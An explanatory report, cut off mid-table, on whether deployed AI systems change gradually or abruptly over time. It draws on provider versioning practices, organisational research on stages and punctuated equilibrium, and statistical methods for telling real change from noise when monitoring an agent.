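# Do deployed AI systems change gradually or abruptly over their operational lifetime?

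## The parts of a deployed AI system and the shapes its change can take

A deployed AI system is an AI model in real use, together with its instructions, tools, memory, serving software and human supervisors. The system keeps changing after release. The company that provides the model replaces it or alters the software around it, customers begin to ask about new things, notes about past work accumulate, and the people who check that work get used to it. Some of these changes are gradual and others are sudden, and they call for different precautions. A gradual change shows up as a trend, so whoever runs the system has to measure the same quantity every month. A sudden change may do damage before the next measurement, so it is better to test the system as soon as some part of it changes, which requires knowing that the change has happened.

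*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists how often to monitor deployed systems among the field's open questions, after three workshops and a review of 87 papers. Workshop participants also described the difficulty of keeping up with vendors' rapid releases. Testing before release does not solve the problem, since most of it happens in controlled settings and the same input can produce different outputs from one run to the next.

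### What can move

An online shop might answer its customers with an AI agent, an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal. The agent reads a message, looks up the order, issues small refunds by itself and passes larger ones to staff. The shop rents the agent's model from a provider and reaches it through an API, an interface that lets the shop's software send text to the provider's computers and get text back. Eight parts of this arrangement can change.

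| Part | What it is | Who or what moves it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers, produced by training, that turn input text into output text | The provider, by putting a new model behind a name; the shop, by choosing another model |
| System prompt | Standing instructions at the start of every conversation, such as the refund policy | The shop; in a provider's own apps, the provider |
| Serving software | The code that carries text to and from the model and runs the agent step by step | The provider's engineers and the shop's |
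| Tools | Programs the agent can call, such as order lookup and refunds | The shop, and outside firms whose services the tools use |
| Context | The text that reaches the model at a given moment, including the agent's own earlier actions | The conversation, which lengthens with every turn, and the software that trims it |
| Stored memory | Notes that last from one conversation to the next | The agent, and anyone with permission to edit the notes |
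| Incoming requests | What customers ask for, and how | Customers, seasons, new products, fraudsters |
| Human supervisors | Staff who approve large refunds and check past conversations | Managers, staff turnover, habit |

A model's weights are a file of numbers that does not change on its own. *Phronix* (2026), a paper on how agents learn, describes a model as stateless, meaning that it generates each answer afresh and keeps nothing except what the calling software puts back into a prompt of limited length. Continuity comes from a loop of code around the model, which engineers call the harness or scaffold. At each step the harness selects the memories that go into the context, presents the available tools, runs the one the model picks and appends the result. Definitions of the harness vary: *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, counts the system prompt and all other fixed code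 outside the weights, while *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) also includes stored memory. The table lists these parts separately because different people change them.

A company that changes nothing in its own system can still end up with new weights, because it requests a model by name and the provider decides which model that name refers to. A name can refer to a snapshot, which is a single frozen version, or it can be an alias for whichever snapshot the provider currently prefers. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that a model ID keeps the same weights for its whole lifetime and that an updated version gets a new ID. OpenAI's *Chat Latest* states that the alias chat-latest refers to a model that OpenAI regularly replaces. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, it released this alias on 5 May 2026 and updated it on 28 May, 24 June, 6 August and 7 October.

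Google sorts its model names into stable, preview, latest and experimental. It swaps the model behind a "latest" name at every release, after two weeks' notice by email, whereas stable models "usually don't change". But since 8 October 2026 Google has routed requests for gemini-3.5-flash, its own example of a stable name, to gemini-3.6-flash. On the same day it began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash, which was only eight weeks old, to gemini-3.8-flash. *Recursive Governance* (2026) points out that a provider's release is not an event in the deploying institution's change control. A firm that requires sign-off for every change of its own may therefore have no procedure for such a change.

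Behaviour can also change while the weights stay fixed. A shop can fix the name of its model but does not control the computation behind that name. Anthropic warns that its request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic (the code that picks each next piece of text from the model's probabilities) can change under the same model ID, and that these updates occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding fault that had degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, both released three days earlier, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. In *Your Model Is a Dependency*, the software engineer César Soto Valero (2026) compares this situation to ordinary software, which relies on components its author chose and on others that those components bring with them.

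Who can change the system prompt depends on how the model is accessed. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company periodically edits the instructions in its own web and mobile apps, but these edits do not affect the API. So the shop's agent would keep the shop's wording, while an employee who drafts replies in the app would work under instructions that Anthropic can change.

Tools can change without announcement. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (2026) reports that a data source in one production system silently switched from percentages to decimals, so that 75 became 0.75. If the shop's fraud score changed in the same way, a rule to refuse refunds above a score of 50 would never apply, even though the agent was still following its instructions correctly.

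People outside the organization running a system can also change its context and memory. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI made background compaction, the automatic shortening of a long context, the default in its agent service. Anthropic's *Release notes* for August 2026 describe a memory that spans two of its products and that users can edit or delete item by item. In some systems the supervisor can change too. The same OpenAI update lets eligible customers have a model, instead of a person, approve or deny an agent's requests to use tools.

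Perhaps few firms could fill in such a table for their own systems. Soto Valero cites a 2026 benchmark of 26 systemically important banks in which fewer than half had a central, tool-based inventory of their AI.

### Four shapes of change

Suppose the shop counts wrong refunds per 100 conversations, once a week for ten weeks. In the invented figures below, every series starts at 2 and ends at 11, so they look identical if you compare only the first and last weeks.

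| Shape | Weeks 1 to 10 |
|---|---|
| Gradual | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11 |
| Abrupt | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 11, 11, 11, 11, 11 |
| Staged, this shop | 2, 2, 2, 5, 5, 5, 5, 11, 11, 11 |
| Staged, another shop | 2, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 11, 11, 11, 11 |
| Threshold, wrong refunds | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 11, 11, 11, 11, 11 |
| Threshold, stored notes (thousands of words) | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 90, 100 |

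Gradual change consists of many small moves in one direction, none of which accounts for most of the total. Here each of the nine weekly steps contributes a ninth. In abrupt change, most of the movement falls in an interval that is short compared with the stable periods around it; the whole rise of nine points comes between weeks five and six. (Long stable periods that keep ending in short upheavals make up what organisational researchers call punctuated equilibrium.)

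Staged change means that every system of a given kind is expected to pass through the same distinguishable stages in the same order. Because this is a claim about a whole class of systems, the example needs two rows. Both shops go from 2 to 5 to 11, on different dates. One shop's series alone would show only two abrupt changes, and even two shops are weak evidence for a claim about every system. "Stage" is also used more loosely. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's life into creation, deployment, operation and maintenance to work out when the cause of a failure was introduced, but it does not predict that behaviour will rise through four levels.

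Threshold change is a sudden visible change that occurs when a slowly moving quantity passes a critical value. Suppose the shop's harness has room for 55,000 words of notes and drops the oldest when they overflow. The oldest note contains an exception to the refund policy, and the notes grow by 10,000 words a week. The exception stays in the context for five weeks and is dropped in the sixth.

The two rows of wrong refunds for abrupt and threshold change are identical, so the error rate alone cannot distinguish them. Anyone who had counted the words in the notes could have forecast the threshold jump from the first weeks, whereas a provider's overnight swap of models comes with no such warning. Real series are also noisy, so telling gradual change from abrupt change takes statistics.

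### The choice of clock and level

The same history can be gradual or abrupt depending on how time is measured. Successive versions of the chat-latest alias lasted 23, 27, 43 and 62 days. If each of the four switches had added one wrong refund per 100 conversations, a daily chart would show long flat stretches with a jump at the end of each. Over the full five months, the change would count as gradual, because each switch would account for only a quarter of the rise. Counted in versions, every change is a jump, because the weights stay fixed until the next version replaces them.

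Calendar time also doesn't show how heavily people use a system. Suppose a gradual effect takes 10,000 conversations to develop fully. A shop with 200 conversations a day would reach that point in 50 days and might notice the gradual change, whereas one with 20,000 a day would reach it in half a day. It makes more sense to track effects that build up through use by the number of interactions, and a provider's updates by calendar date or version.

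The timing of some changes depends on what happens within a single session. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained for weeks of worse results. One cause, according to the company's account as relayed by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), was a 26 March update meant to clear the model's older thinking once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the clearing repeat on every later turn of that session, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Users who never took a break of more than an hour during a session would not have triggered the bug.

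The Claude Code episode also shows that whether change looks gradual or abrupt depends on the level of observation. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* dates another cause to 4 March, when Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium. The last cause was a line added to the system prompt on 16 April to make answers shorter. It hurt coding quality, and Anthropic withdrew it four days later. Each change was made on a specific date, but each affected a different slice of the traffic on a different schedule, and Anthropic writes that the aggregate looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation". At first, the company had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and its internal tests did not reproduce the faults.

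Abrupt changes in individual agents can produce a gradual change in the average across a fleet. Suppose ten shops each run one refund agent, and each week a different agent goes overnight from 2 wrong refunds per 100 to 11. Each agent changes abruptly, but the fleet's average rises steadily by 0.9 wrong refunds per 100 each week for ten weeks. A single odd reply is hardly evidence of change, because a refund is either right or wrong and an unchanged model may answer the same request differently tomorrow.

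Organisational researchers met the same difficulty long before. Weick and Quinn (1999) argued that a distant observer sees routine and inertia with occasional revolutions, while a closer one sees constant small adjustments. Claude Code showed the opposite pattern, with change that looked continuous from a distance and like separate events up close. So distance does not always make change look sudden, and a statement that a system "changed gradually" is incomplete without a timescale and a level of observation.

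### Change in behaviour and change in risk

Behaviour is what the system does with the requests it gets. Risk is how likely harm is, and how large. Risk can change while behaviour stays the same. Suppose the shop's agent handles 1,000 conversations a day and issues a wrong refund in 20 of them, with a limit of $50 on any refund it issues alone. Those mistakes can cost the shop at most $1,000 a day. If a manager raises the limit to $5,000 and the agent's error rate stays the same, the possible loss rises to $100,000 a day.

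Chen and colleagues make this point about agents that operate computers, where the same policy (the rule for choosing actions) has a different risk profile once someone connects it to tools, accounts and permissions. They also distinguish where a failure becomes visible from where the condition that enabled it entered. In the shop, risk jumped on the day the manager changed the limit. The first $5,000 mistake might come months later, and an investigator who looked only at what the agent did that week would miss the change that made the mistake possible.

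Supervisors can also change the risk, even if the agent stays the same. If the agent issues twenty wrong refunds a day and staff catch and reverse nine in ten, two get through. If staff grow tired of checking and catch only half, ten get through.

Conversely, a new snapshot might greet customers differently, write shorter sentences and put the order number first, but issue exactly the same refunds. Comparing old and new replies would flag nearly every conversation, and a shop that treated every such difference as an alarm would soon stop reading its alarms. The shop needs to track at least two things, what the agent does and what it is able to do, and these may change differently. For example, the agent's error rate may rise gradually over a year, while the permissions behind it change in a single edit.

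## Stage models and punctuated equilibrium in research on teams and organizations

Researchers have argued for decades about whether teams and companies develop through a fixed sequence of stages or stay much the same for long periods and then change abruptly, a pattern called punctuated equilibrium. They could follow a team from its first meeting to its last, and some followed companies for twenty years, whereas most deployed AI systems are only a few years old. Their work shows what both patterns look like in real cases and how each idea can fail.

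### Tuckman's sequence

The best-known stage model comes from the psychologist Bruce Tuckman, who reviewed earlier studies of small groups in 1965 and proposed that every group goes through four stages, called forming, storming, norming and performing. During forming, members find out what the task is and how they should behave. During storming, they quarrel over who leads and how to proceed. They settle on shared roles and rules during norming, and give most of their energy to the work during performing. In 1977 Tuckman and Mary Ann Jensen added a fifth stage, adjourning, in which the group breaks up. The studies Tuckman reviewed in 1965 were mainly of therapy groups, self-study groups and T-groups, whose members meet to learn from their own behaviour towards one another. Such groups don't normally have to deliver a product to an outsider by a deadline.

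In a stage model, as Gersick (1988) describes it in *Time and Transition in Work Teams*, all groups follow the same path, and none can reach the fourth stage without going through the first three. A team that works smoothly from its first hour and never quarrels therefore counts against the model. Development runs forwards, and a group's surroundings may hold it back but cannot change the stages or their order. Arrow (1997), in *Stability, Bistability, and Instability in Small Group Influence Patterns*, adds that change in these models comes from inside the group, because settling one problem brings up the next. For instance, once a first pecking order has relieved the members' uncertainty, they start to contest it.

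Stage models are much less definite about time. Tuckman pointed out that such models explain little about what moves a group to the next stage or how long each stage lasts. This makes them hard to refute, because if a team quarrels in its fourth month, a proponent can always say it is still in the storming stage. Arrow wanted to test a stage model but gave up, partly because two weeks of data were unusable and partly because she would have had to decide arbitrarily when each stage ends. Researchers also disagree on the number of stages, with proposals ranging from three to six. Before Gersick's study, Marshall Scott Poole had already shown that groups reach decisions through many different sequences.

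### Eight teams observed from beginning to end

Connie Gersick, an organisational researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, came across evidence against stage models such as Tuckman's while working on a larger study of what makes groups effective. In 1980 and 1981 she attended every meeting of four project teams. Afterwards she noticed that no single stage model fitted all four, and that some activities the models put in sequence had happened at the same time or in reverse order. She drafted a new model from the transcripts, and in 1982 and 1983 she followed four more teams with different tasks and settings. The eight teams lasted between seven days and six months, and each had to deliver a specific product to outsiders by a deadline.

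To compare the later teams, Gersick condensed transcripts of 50 pages or more into one-page lists of events. In all eight histories, she looked for the decisions that set the product's basic shape. She also noted which topics and habits lasted over several meetings and when they stopped.

Each team settled on an approach almost at once. Three management students agreed in the first minute of a five-minute meeting that their assignment, which their professor had defined as a problem of organisation design, was really a strategy problem. For two full meetings they ignored the assigned reading and planned their client's growth. Four bank executives designing a new type of account spent their first two meetings listing questions about the new federal rules. Five hospital administrators planning a retreat for managers chose trust as its theme and then rejected one idea after another for six weeks.

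Gersick calls this inertia, in the physical sense that a body at rest stays at rest and a moving body keeps its course. The students worked fast and the administrators made no progress, but both kept to the approach of their first meeting. About halfway to the deadline, every team changed its approach.

| Team | Task | Planned time | Turning point | What happened there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three students | Analyse a management case | 11 days | Day 6 | They revised their first draft and planned a new one |
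| Five students | Analyse a management case | 15 days | Day 7 | They stopped arguing about the task and outlined the analysis |
| Four students | Analyse a management case | 7 days | Day 4 | They agreed on goals and an outline |
| Fundraising committee | Design a way to evaluate agencies | 3 months | Third of four meetings | Members revised their first plan and agreed on a final one |
| Bank executives | Design a new account | 34 days | Day 17 | They designed the whole account in outline |
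| Hospital administrators | Plan a retreat | 12 weeks | Week 6 | They chose a complete programme |
| Psychiatrists and social workers | Reorganise two treatment units | 17 weeks | Week 9 | The leader picked one of three plans and dissolved the team |
| University staff | Design a computer institute | 14 weeks | Week 7 | They widened the task and committed themselves to it |

On day 6, after hearing their professor in class, the students decided that their work needed far more on organisation design, and one remarked that they were very short of time. The bankers invited two computer experts to their third meeting and finished the basic design in about two hours. The hospital administrators chose a management simulation about being caught between one's boss and one's staff. Someone had mentioned that theme at the first meeting, but the group had not pursued it because it did not fit the plan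 for a retreat about trust.

At these meetings, teams also finished or dropped their first agenda, members worried aloud about the time, and most teams had new contact with the people who had given them the task. They left with a plan and carried it out without reconsidering it. The team of psychiatrists and social workers was an exception, since its members expressed no urgency and its leader ended the project by choosing for them. The other seven teams had a final burst of activity at their last meetings, but they used it to edit and prepare what they already had.

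Gersick describes the transitions as falling precisely halfway, which is slightly too strong. The 15-day team made its transition on day 7 (the middle day is day 8), and for the fundraising committee she gives only the number of the meeting. Still, teams with a week and teams with several months made the transition at about the same fraction of their time. The university team took six months over a project planned for 14 weeks. Its transition came in week 7, halfway to its official deadline and well before the middle of its actual life. So the timing followed the schedule that members had in mind.

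Gersick argues that the midpoint works like an alarm clock. Members have as much time left as they have used, which makes it easy to compare their progress with what remains to be done. If they see a problem, they look for new ideas, and after half a project they know enough to use them. The jump therefore draws on slow learning that had produced little visible progress, which resembles threshold change. But a team may feel the urgency and still be unable to make progress, or it may be content with its work and carry on as before.

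Gersick calls the periods before and after the transition phases, to distinguish them from stages. A stage consists of the same behaviour in every group, whereas a phase is a stretch of time in one group's life that may contain any behaviour. She compares phases to the parts of an American football game, which always has quarters and a half-time break, though a team may play in any style during any quarter. Tuckman's model thus predicts what groups will do and in what order, but not when, while Gersick's predicts when they will change course, but not what they will do before and after.

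The evidence is detailed but thin. Gersick calls her study hypothesis-generating and her model provisional. She did not pick the teams at random, three of the eight came from one university, and she alone judged where the turning points were. She already had the model in mind when she analysed the second four teams. She found the same pattern in laboratory groups in a follow-up published in 1989, so it does not depend on the groups being in real organisations. It may still depend on having a deadline, and she restricts her claims to groups that work to a time limit and have some freedom to change how they work.

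### Deep structure and what breaks it

*Revolutionary Change Theories* (Gersick, 1991) compares theories of change from fields as different as adult development, the history of science and evolutionary biology. Its central concept is deep structure, the basic choices that hold a system in its present pattern, including which parts make it up and which activities keep it going. During a stable period, the system makes small adjustments that leave these choices intact. In a revolutionary period, the choices are dismantled and the system settles into a new pattern based on different ones.

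For the three students, the deep structure was perhaps the decision to treat the case as a strategy problem and ignore the professor. They could rewrite any paragraph of their draft without changing that decision. Deep structure lasts because its elements support one another. For example, if the students don't read the assigned material, they won't come across a reason to doubt that the case is a strategy problem.

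According to Gersick, a deep structure becomes vulnerable when internal changes put the system's parts at odds with one another or with their surroundings, or when the surroundings change so that the system can no longer get the resources it needs. She does not think such trouble causes a revolution by itself, because people can tolerate a bad fit for a long time. Often, a revolution starts only after a failure, the arrival of a newcomer with no loyalty to the old choices, or a temporal milestone.

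The concept risks being circular. If a researcher waits for a large change and then labels whatever changed as deep, no observation could count against the theory. To avoid this, the manager of the online shop with the refund agent would have to list the parts of the deep structure beforehand. The list might include the model behind the agent, the size of refund it can issue alone and the kinds of case that go to staff. Rewording the greeting would then count as a small adjustment, and removing the refund limit as a change of deep structure, whatever happened to the error rate afterwards.

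### From teams to companies

Michael Tushman and Elaine Romanelli had proposed a similar model for companies in 1985, in which a company keeps one combination of strategy, structure and distribution of power for years and then replaces most of it at once. *Organizational Transformation as Punctuated Equilibrium* (Romanelli and Tushman, 1994) tested the model's main arguments on US minicomputer producers. A large majority of the transformations were rapid and affected most or all areas of a company's activity. Small changes did not add up to fundamental ones. Transformations were more likely after major changes in the environment and after a new chief executive arrived.

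The finding about small changes matters most for deployed AI systems because, if it held generally, an operator could let a hundred minor edits pass and test only the big ones. But a study of one turbulent young industry is not enough to show that it holds generally, and a replication in a calmer industry had mixed results. The replication, *Punctuated Equilibrium Model of Organizational Transformation* (Wischnevsky and Damanpour, 2005), followed 50 US bank holding companies from 1975 to 1995. Revolutionary transformations were common, but so were non-revolutionary ones, in which a bank remade itself without changing everything at once.

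The evidence supported the proposed triggers of revolutionary change better than the proposed pattern of change. Among the banks, too, revolutionary change was more likely after a major shift in regulation or the appointment of a top executive from outside the company. Banks whose results had fallen severely were less likely to transform themselves, contrary to what one might expect. Revolutionary change also made no significant difference to banks' later performance. So it would be unwise to assume that an organisation with a badly performing AI system will soon overhaul it, or that a complete overhaul will work better than piecemeal repair.

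### The first months of a new technology

The closest precedent for deployed AI is research on what people do with a new technology after they install it. Tyre and Orlikowski (1994), in *Windows of Opportunity*, examined this in three manufacturing and service organisations. Users explored and modified a technology for a fairly brief period after its introduction. The technology and the habits around it then became fixed, often with unsolved problems that people learned to work around. Later changes came in episodes, when something unexpected happened or users discovered a new possibility.

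*Exploiting Opportunities for Technological Improvement in Organizations*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, presents the same research for managers. It reports that the initial burst of activity falls dramatically after the first few months, as attention moves to regular production. It also explains why other researchers had seen gradual improvement. Most of them had measured whole firms or factories, where the learning curve (the regular fall in cost or error as experience grows) looks smooth, even though individual technologies within those factories changed in bursts. Averaging many such uneven histories can produce a smooth curve, as it did for the ten refund agents.

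For the shop, this would mean frequent edits to the system prompt and refund rules in the first weeks, then a long period in which staff no longer ask whether the rules make sense. Suppose the agent handles returned gifts badly, and staff get used to correcting those cases by hand. After a few months, the corrections are part of somebody's job and nobody thinks of the problem as a fault in the agent, so it remains even though no one decided to keep it.

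Deployed AI differs from those technologies because its provider can replace the model remotely, on the provider's own schedule, whereas a factory's machine stays as it is unless someone at the factory or a service engineer alters it. A new version may reopen the window by giving users something unexpected to deal with. It may also disrupt their workarounds without their noticing. For example, if the new version handles returned gifts correctly, staff who go on "correcting" it out of habit will introduce new errors.

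### Challenges to the punctuated model

Seers and Woodruff (1997) asked whether the midpoint transition Gersick found reflects group development or only people pacing their work against a deadline. This is partly compatible with Gersick's account, since she also explains the timing by pacing. The disagreement is then about how widely her model applies. If a deadline produces the pattern, a group without one has no reason to change course at any particular time, and the model loses most of its predictive power.

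Arrow did roughly this kind of test with existing data on 20 groups of three or four students, who met two hours a week for 13 weeks as teams in a fictional consulting firm. They got a new task every week and had to finish it by the end of the meeting, so they had no long project to pace. Half the groups met face to face and half used a computer conferencing system. The two halves swapped technologies in weeks 7 and 8, and week 7 was also the midpoint of the study.

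Every week, members ranked everyone in the group by influence over its decisions. Arrow calculated how similar each group's pattern of influence was from one week to another, on a scale from −1 (a complete reversal) to +1 (no change). She compared three models. In robust equilibrium, a group fluctuates briefly, finds a stable order and then keeps it whatever happens. In punctuated equilibrium, a group keeps its first order until a shock or a milestone, then adopts a different one. Such a group is bistable, meaning it can settle into either of two patterns. In adaptive response, a group changes its structure when conditions change or when it thinks it is doing badly.

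| Weeks compared | Groups meeting face to face | Groups meeting by computer |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 with weeks 3 to 13 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Weeks 3 to 13 with one another | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Weeks before the midpoint with weeks after it | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Weeks within the same half | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The computer groups fitted robust equilibrium. Their first week had little in common with what followed, and their structure was steadier from the third week on. The face-to-face groups fitted the bistable pattern better, because weeks from the same half resembled each other more than weeks from different halves. However, the gap between the similarity scores, 0.14 and 0.25, is small, and Arrow writes that the change "hardly qualifies as a 'restructuring.'" She cannot tell whether the midpoint or the switch in technology caused the change. Members agreed on only about half of their rankings, which kept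 all the similarity scores low.

In her study, groups did not reorganise after weeks in which they thought they had done badly, but their results did not count towards course grades, so they had little reason to care. The computer groups settled into a stable order, except for the three that gained or lost members early on. With so few groups, this is only a hint that the same kind of group can develop differently depending on what happens in its first weeks.

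Chang, Bordia and Duck (2003) tried to reconcile the two models by applying them to different aspects of the same 25 teams. They hypothesised that the teams' awareness of time and the pacing of their work would follow a punctuated pattern, while the way members dealt with one another would progress steadily. If they are right, whether a team develops gradually or abruptly depends on what is measured. Garfield and Dennis (2012) also worked towards an integrated model, by looking at what happens when new technology disrupts a group's routines.

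A more radical objection is that stability is the wrong starting point. In *The art of continuous change*, Brown and Eisenhardt (1997) accept that the punctuated model dominates academic interest, but argue that many firms compete by changing all the time. They studied product development in computer companies, where launching new products was routine and didn't require a crisis. Weick and Quinn call the punctuated pattern episodic change and the constant one continuous change.

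Wanda Orlikowski, who had described the brief window with Marcie Tyre, later argued for continuous change. AcaWiki's *Improvising organizational transformation over time* summarises her study of a firm whose staff kept adapting their working practices, often in ways nobody had anticipated beforehand. She thought the particular adaptations were specific to that firm, but that ongoing improvisation was likely to occur elsewhere. Her two results are compatible if people stop modifying a technology after a few months but keep finding new ways to work with it. In the shop, the system prompt might stay unchanged for a year while customer-service staff gradually start using the agent for complaints, product advice and other jobs that nobody tested it for.

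### What carries over to deployed AI systems

Punctuated equilibrium yields three predictions about deployed AI systems that measurements could contradict. The research on teams and organizations does not establish how AI systems change, since a team of bankers has little in common with a rented model.

One prediction is that behaviour stays stable between changes to the system's parts. If the weights, system prompt, serving software and tools stay the same, the shop's rate of wrong refunds should stay about the same too, and most of its movement over a year should come in the days after a change. Because the theory allows small adjustments during stable periods, the shop has to define "small" in advance. It might predict that the rate will move by less than one wrong refund per 100 conversations between changes and by more than three at some of the changes. A steady climb from 2 to 11 per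 100 with every part held fixed would refute this prediction. So would a climb caused by notes accumulating in the agent's memory, if the shop had counted those notes as unimportant.

Another prediction is that large changes are triggered by an event outside the system or a date on the calendar. In the studies of companies, the triggers were new executives and new regulation, and in Gersick's teams the trigger was the halfway point to a deadline. For a deployed agent, the triggers would include a provider's release, a new manager or a contract renewal. A large change in behaviour without such an event would count against the prediction.

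The shop can easily fool itself here, because so many parts of a deployed system change that some event nearly always lies close to any jump. Suppose the shop's log contains one event every 14 days, and the shop counts a match when a jump falls within three days of an event. Each event then covers seven of every 14 days, so half of all jumps would match even if the events had nothing to do with them. The shop should therefore list the events before it looks at the error rate, and compare the number of matches with the number expected by chance.

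The last prediction is that deployed systems do not all go through the same stages in the same order. A researcher could test this by recording when staff at twenty shops check every refund, when they check only a sample, and when they look only at complaints. A stage model would gain support if all twenty shops went through these arrangements in that order, and would lose support if some began with samples and others returned to checking everything after a bad month.

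Published lifecycle frameworks for agents are not evidence for a stage model, although they also use a sequence of named stages. Chen and colleagues' four stages, for instance, come in a fixed order because an agent has to be built before anyone can deploy it. Risk might fall across these stages if a developer introduces the most serious weakness during creation and a later repair removes it. Showing that risk grows in stages would require measuring the risk of many agents at each stage and finding the same progression in them.

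The analogy with teams is weakest on timing, the most specific part of Gersick's theory. In her account, transitions happen because people know how much time they have used and how much is left. A frozen model's weights do not record how long it has been in service, and it can take account of a deadline only if the date and the deadline appear in its context. An agent with a two-week project and a calendar might conceivably change its approach halfway through the project, but there is no reason to expect such a change halfway through the period in which a business uses the model.

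Inertia also has a different cause in deployed AI systems. Gersick's teams kept to their first approach because members took it for granted and overlooked ideas that did not fit, whereas a model's weights stay the same because nobody overwrites the file. A provider can replace the weights overnight and restore the old ones the next day, which no one could do with a team. The provider can make this change without a crisis, even if the old weights are still useful.

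The people around the model fit the theory better than the model does. Managers have budgets and review dates, and staff form habits that outlast the reasons for them. Some theories of accidents propose stages by which organisations slide into danger, but these concern the people who run a system, not the equipment. Tyre and Orlikowski's early window should also apply more readily to the people than to the model. An organisation that wants to correct how its staff use an agent would do well to act in the first few months, or to use the arrival of a new version to revisit questions that staff have stopped asking.

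## How to tell slow change from sudden change in data

Two test scores are not enough to show whether a system behaves steadily between changes to its parts. Suppose the online shop tests its refund agent on 200 customer requests in January, and the agent handles 90% of them correctly. In June it handles 84%. Its accuracy may have fallen by about a quarter of a point every week, or by all six points on one night in March. It may also have dropped to 80% and partly recovered. Or the agent may not have changed at all, and chance made the January score a little high and the June score a little low.

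Singer and Willett, whose 2003 textbook on repeated measurements is the basis of *A Framework for Investigating Change over Time*, call for at least three measurements. With only two, researchers can't see the shape of a change or separate real change from measurement error.

More measurements help only if they are close enough together. In *What Is the Shape of Developmental Change?*, Adolph, Robinson and colleagues (2008) took daily records of 32 motor skills in infants and deleted days to simulate observations made every 2 to 31 days. One infant had switched between being able and unable to stand 21 times over several weeks, but in monthly samples seemed to learn to stand in a single step. Gaps longer than seven days severely distorted the apparent pattern of change.

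Sparse sampling can also hide jumps. Adolph and colleagues cite research in which infants measured every day grew by as much as 1.65 cm in one day and then not at all for days or weeks. Quarterly or yearly measurements produce the smooth curves of a standard growth chart. Sparse sampling therefore tends to make a yes-or-no skill look more abrupt than it was, and a measured quantity look smoother. Anyone who tested OpenAI's chat-latest alias every three months from 5 May 2026 would have seen the updates of 28 May and 24 June as one change.

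### How far an unchanged system moves

An unchanged model rarely gets exactly the same score twice. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested coding agents on 500 software problems, using twelve combinations of model, harness and temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each next piece of text. They ran each combination ten times without changing anything, and its best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent scored between 19.8% and 25.2% at temperature zero, where a model should in theory always give the same output. In practice, rounding and the way servers group requests can change a word early in a run, and everything the agent does afterwards builds on that word.

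A null test measures noise by comparing an unchanged system with itself. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, asked 40 model configurations the same questions twice, and the two scores typically differed by about 3 points. The difference was statistically significant in 2 of the 40 cases, about as many as chance would produce at the 5% level. A null test is better spread over several days, because Kaplan's readings of an unmodified model also varied by up to about 3 points between server instances.

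Single answers vary even more than totals. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web-programming agents, 113 of 980 tasks passed in one run and failed in another with the same coding model at temperature zero. A list of requests that the shop's agent handled last month and fails today is therefore weak evidence that the agent got worse, unless the shop also counts the requests that failed last month and succeed today.

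The shop can reduce the noise by asking the same questions every time and comparing the answers question by question, which is called paired comparison. If January's questions were easier than June's, the score would fall even if the agent hadn't changed. With the same questions, differences in difficulty largely cancel out. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates how large a difference between two models must be to be significant on a coding test of 164 questions when the models solve about half of them. The threshold is about 11 points if each model gets different questions and 8 points if they get the same ones. It falls to 2 to 4 points if each model also answers every question many times and the tester averages the results.

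Naufel Arnob, an engineer at the software company Verne, tested a small model in ten identical runs on 150 maths problems, and its scores ranged from 81.3% to 86.0% (Arnob, 2026, *LLM regression testing*). Of the 45 pairs of runs, 10 differed by at least 3 points, so a rule that treats a 3-point gap as a real decline would have raised ten false alarms. A paired test raised none, but with only one run per version, this setup could not reliably detect a real change of less than about 8 points. Arnob estimates that 500 problems with ten repeats each would lower that threshold to 1.4 points.

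Whether to add repeats or questions depends on what the shop wants to know. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou (2026) found that repeats could reduce uncertainty about a model's score on one code benchmark by at most 23%, because most of the uncertainty came from the choice of problems. But Zhou was estimating how well a model would do on new problems. When the shop compares its agent with itself on a fixed set, much of that uncertainty cancels out, so repeats help more.

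### Averages over many agents

A fleet's average can rise steadily even when each agent changes overnight, if the agents change on different dates. Suppose a company runs 100 agents, and each one switches from always asking staff about unusual refunds to never asking. If the switches are spread evenly over 20 weeks, the share of agents that never ask rises by 5 percentage points a week.

Psychologists have long known that averaging can make sudden changes look gradual. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* recalls William Estes's warning that one average curve can come from infinitely many sets of individual curves. Moore and Kuchibhotla (2022), in *Slow or sudden*, argue that neuroscientists came to see reward learning in animals as slow partly because they averaged over animals that had each improved quickly, but at different times. They suggest lining up the curves on the day each animal reached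 a set standard, instead of on the first day of training.

This remedy can itself create a jump. If an agent's score only fluctuates, the first day it crosses a chosen line will usually be an unusually high day, so lining up many such agents on that day will produce a bump. The company would do better to line up its agents on a date from its change log, such as the day each one received a new system prompt.

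A study could also look at the individual agents in week 10. If each agent switches overnight, about 50 of them always ask and 50 never do. If they all change gradually, each one asks about half the time. The average is 50% in both cases, but you can distinguish them by counting how many agents ask at each rate.

### Metrics that demand a long run of successes

A score can also collapse while the ability behind it declines steadily. Suppose an agent must get all 50 steps of a task right, and each step succeeds or fails independently. If the chance of getting a step right is p, the chance of finishing the task is p^50. The table shows how the chance of finishing changes as p falls from 99% to 90%, one percentage point a week.

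| Week | Reliability per step | Success on the 50-step task |
|---|---|---|
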